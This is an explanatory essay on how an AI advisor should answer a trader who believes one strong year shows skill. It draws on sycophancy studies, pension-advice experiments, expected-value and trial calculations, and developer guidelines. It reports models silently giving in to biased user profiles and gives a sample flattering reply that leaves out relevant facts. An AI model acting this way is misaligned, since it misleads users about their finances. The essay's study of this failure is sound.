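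Users can also influence a model without arguing. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, asked eight models questions with known answers about company accounts. In some versions the user rejected the model's answer, with or without proposing a wrong one. In another, the prompt included an invented profile of the user, with beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer. The table shows how often three of the models were right on one of the two question sets.

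| Model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | Profile favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |

Open disagreement did not sway GPT-5.2 at all, but the profile nearly halved its accuracy. Only 26% of its answers acknowledged the profile's influence, so a user would seldom have noticed it. When a second model first removed the biased information, accuracy recovered to 67% for GPT-5.2 and 61% for Gemini 3 Pro.

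Zhao and colleagues wrote each profile to conflict with the correct answer, so an ordinary profile should do less harm. The effect also varied with the task. Profiles did not reduce Opus 4.5's accuracy on a harder set of questions, where models had to find the documents themselves.

Many assistants now remember facts about their users. An advisor whose memory contains "considers themselves a gifted trader" might misread a brokerage statement in the user's favour without being asked to. The advisor should use such a note to understand what the user wants, but not to calculate what the account earned.

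### How users respond to advice

The number-sequence experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* showed that true examples can mislead people. The paper also explains why they would mislead even a perfectly rational user. In its model, an advisor chooses examples to fit whatever the user currently believes, and the user doesn't know this.

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance they have an edge, and asks the advisor to go through their trades. Suppose also that 60% of a skilled trader's trades look well judged, compared with 40% of a lucky trader's. Each trade that looks well judged multiplies the odds of an edge by 1.5, and each one that doesn't divides them by 1.5. If the advisor picks trades at random, the trader's belief will tend to move toward the truth.

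A sycophantic advisor instead picks trades to match what the trader says. A trader who claims to be skilled will see about 60% well-judged trades, whether or not the claim is true. After 50 trades, 30 of them well judged, this trader's belief that they are skilled rises from 30% to 96%. A trader who claims to have been lucky will see about 40% well-judged trades, and the same belief will fall below 1%.

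If 30% of such traders say they are skilled and 70% say they were lucky, their average belief that they are skilled stays at 30%. Nearly all of them are now sure whether they have an edge, but as a group they have learned nothing about who has one.

The experiment used GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. After seeing 2-4-6, participants guessed the rule and stated their confidence, then saw two more sequences and revised their guess and confidence.

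| How the model chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The large fall in confidence was warranted, because most people in the random group still had the wrong rule. More people in that group left before giving a final rating, so the comparison is less exact. The game was abstract and participants had nothing at stake, so the effect on someone's beliefs about their own career could be larger or smaller.

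Random sequences also helped more than sequences chosen to contradict the guess, so an advisor that tries to avoid sycophancy by looking for the trader's worst decisions would make a similar mistake. It should go through all the trades, or a random sample of them.

Even good advice only partly affects what people do. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a performance-based bonus. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own.

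The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between their recommendations. Most participants (81%) changed their portfolios, nearly all of them toward the recommendation, but on average they moved only about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

Some participants wrongly believed that their original portfolio was better than the recommended one in every respect. They revised their portfolios as much as the others did, but less of the change was in the direction of the advice. The trader may likewise change the plan without making it much safer. However, Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs only after participants had decided, so some may have been justifying their choice.

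An advisor should give its real estimate, even if it expects users to move only halfway toward it. Some users follow advice completely, so an advisor that tells the trader "1%" in the hope that they settle on 3% may leave them with the wrong figure. Anyone who discovered the habit of exaggerating would also have good reason to ignore the advisor's next estimate. The advisor should also give its reasons, even if they persuade nobody, because the user needs them to find mistakes.

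### Why a 3% chance can justify one action and not another

Whether to act on a claim depends on its probability and on the stakes. Let *G* be how much better off the user is for acting if the claim is true, and *L* how much worse off they are for acting if it is false. Acting has a positive expected value when the probability of the claim is above this threshold:

threshold = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose the user earns $60,000 a year and has $1.5 million to invest, which is a generous assumption. With a 10-point edge, they would earn $150,000 a year more than the index, or $90,000 after subtracting the lost salary. Without an edge, they might trail the index by 2 points, or $30,000, and lose $90,000 in total with the salary included. Leaving the job therefore breaks even if the chance of having an edge is 50%. If the chance is 3%, leaving has an expected value of 0.03 × $90,000 − 0.97 × $90,000,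 or about −$85,000 a year.

With $100,000 to invest, even a guaranteed 10-point edge would earn only $10,000 more than the index. That doesn't replace the salary, so no probability of having an edge would justify resigning. The user's capital can therefore matter more than the estimate of that probability, and the advisor should ask about it early. It should also ask whether the user made the 30% in their spare time. If so, they can keep any edge without resigning, and leaving would gain them only what the extra hours add.

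The calculation also overstates the plan's value because it counts every dollar equally. Losing next month's rent money hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

The decision is different if the user keeps the job and trades with only $10,000. A 10-point edge would earn $1,000 a year more than the index, while trailing it by 2 points would cost $200. With a 3% chance of having the edge, the expected result is about $164 a year less than the index would earn. Plenty of hobbies cost more, and the trial would produce an accurate record of the user's results. An advisor can reasonably support it if the user enjoys trading and could afford to lose the whole $10,000.

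Suppose another user describes a symptom that has a 3% chance of indicating a serious illness. A blood test costs $50, detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people, who then each spend $500 on further checks. If early treatment prevents harm that the user would pay $100,000 to avoid, the expected benefit is 0.03 × 0.9 × $100,000, or $2,700. The expected cost, including false alarms, is about $99. The test would be worthwhile at any risk above roughly one in 900.

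The advisor can tell this user that they are probably healthy and should have the test anyway. England's national guideline on suspected cancer follows similar reasoning and usually recommends urgent referral for adults whose risk is 3% or higher. A positive result would raise the probability only to about 22%, which might justify a scan but not major surgery. If the test were riskier or less accurate, the advice to have it could change too.

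### A trial that could change the decision

Information helps a decision only if some possible result would lead to a different choice. To get from 3% to the 50% threshold, the trader needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 32, but another year like the last one has a ratio of only 1.4.

Comparing the account with a fund that holds similar shares would help, because it removes movements unrelated to the trader's choices. Suppose this halves the tracking error to 10%. In the next table, the trader either has a 10-point edge over the comparison fund or has none, and passes by beating it by an average of at least 10 points a year.

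| Trial | Unskilled traders who pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year against the index | 31% | 5% | 2.2% |
| One year against similar shares | 16% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Three years against similar shares | 4% | 27% | 1.6% |
| Six years against similar shares | 0.7% | 68% | 1.5% |

Half of the traders with a 10-point edge would fail each of these trials, because the pass mark equals their true average. Failing is therefore only weak evidence that a trader lacks this edge, and even a pass can't justify resigning until some years have gone by.

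The trader has to fix the method, the comparison fund and the pass mark before the trial starts. Otherwise they can compare themselves with whichever fund did worst, or restart after a bad month, and an unskilled trader will pass much more often than the table shows.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of its Model Spec in October 2026. That version is organized around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for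 themselves.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that applies directly to the trader's case. It warns models against both seeking immediate approval and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or overlooked consequences, and raise these where appropriate. It may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision.

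Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The trader is a harder case than the angry email, because the trader might regret either resigning or never having tried.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to calibrate its uncertainty to the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific bodies. Claude should therefore not defer to a consensus automatically, but it needs good reasons to depart from one. They also ask Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and they count a deliberately vague answer meant to placate someone as a breach of honesty.

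Their definition of deception includes selective emphasis and technically true statements that create a false impression. By that definition, an advisor that lists only the trader's best decisions is being deceptive, even if it describes them accurately.

The constitution also counts excessive caution as a failure. Its examples include poor answers to financial questions, needless warnings, and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions. If someone decides on a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should respect that the choice is theirs.

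Under either document, then, the advisor should tell the trader plainly that an edge is unlikely. If the trader still decides to resign, the advisor should help them work out a budget rather than keep repeating the warning. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of these aims. Training a model to disagree more isn't enough to achieve them, since that can also make it ignore good evidence.

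### A reply to the trader

Suppose the trader has given only the figures in the running example and says they feel sure. A good reply might read:

> I wouldn't leave your job because of this year. I think there's about a 3% chance that you have a lasting edge of around 10 points a year over the index. That's a rough figure, but I'd be surprised if it should be above 10%. Your 30% is a very good result, but your returns typically differ from the index by about 20 points in a year, so luck alone often produces a lead like yours. Out of 10,000 traders, I'd expect about 270 to have a year almost exactly like this one, and only about 7 of those to have that kind of edge. Some facts could change my estimate. Have you had any other accounts or strategies, including ones you closed? What did the whole account return after costs, and how did a fund of similar shares do? If this was the best of ten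 attempts, I'd go below 1%. If you have nine more years with the same average lead, I'd go up to about a third. It would also help to know how much you have to invest, because even a real edge may not replace your salary. To find out whether you have an edge, you could keep the job and trade with money you can afford to lose, perhaps $10,000. I'd write down your method and choose a fund of similar shares for comparison before you start, and stop if the account falls to $7,000. If you've beaten that fund by an average of 10 points a year after three years, I'd raise my estimate to roughly one in four, which would be a good reason to continue but not yet to resign. You know better than I do how much you'd enjoy this and how much risk your household can take. If you decide to leave anyway, I can help you work out how long your savings would last.

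The recommendation comes first because it answers the question the user asked. The estimate refers to an edge of a stated size, so the user can't mistake it for the chance of another profitable year, which is far higher. The "one in four" is based on the assumption that the account follows the comparison fund twice as closely as it follows the index. The advisor should check this assumption once it has seen the trades.

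A dismissive reply might read: "Markets are efficient, so nobody beats the index in the long run. Your year was luck. Keep your job." The recommendation is right, but the first sentence is false and the second is much too certain. The user also can't tell what evidence would point to skill. If they know of one investor who has beaten the index for decades, they have a reason to reject the rest of the reply.

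A flattering reply might read: "An 18-point lead is outstanding, and it shows real discipline. With results like these, going full time could be an exciting next step." The lead is unusual, but the reply leaves out how many unskilled traders have a lead that large, and the record doesn't show whether the user was disciplined. Adding "of course, all trading involves risk" wouldn't fix this, because the same warning applies to a trader with an edge.

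The user may well answer the good reply with "I hear you, but I really believe in this." That adds almost no evidence, so the estimate should stay near 3%. They may also look for a compromise, as most people in the pension experiment did, and some compromises are much worse than the trial. For example, keeping the job but moving all their savings into the trading account would protect their salary but put the savings at risk. The advisor should point this out before the user settles on such a plan.
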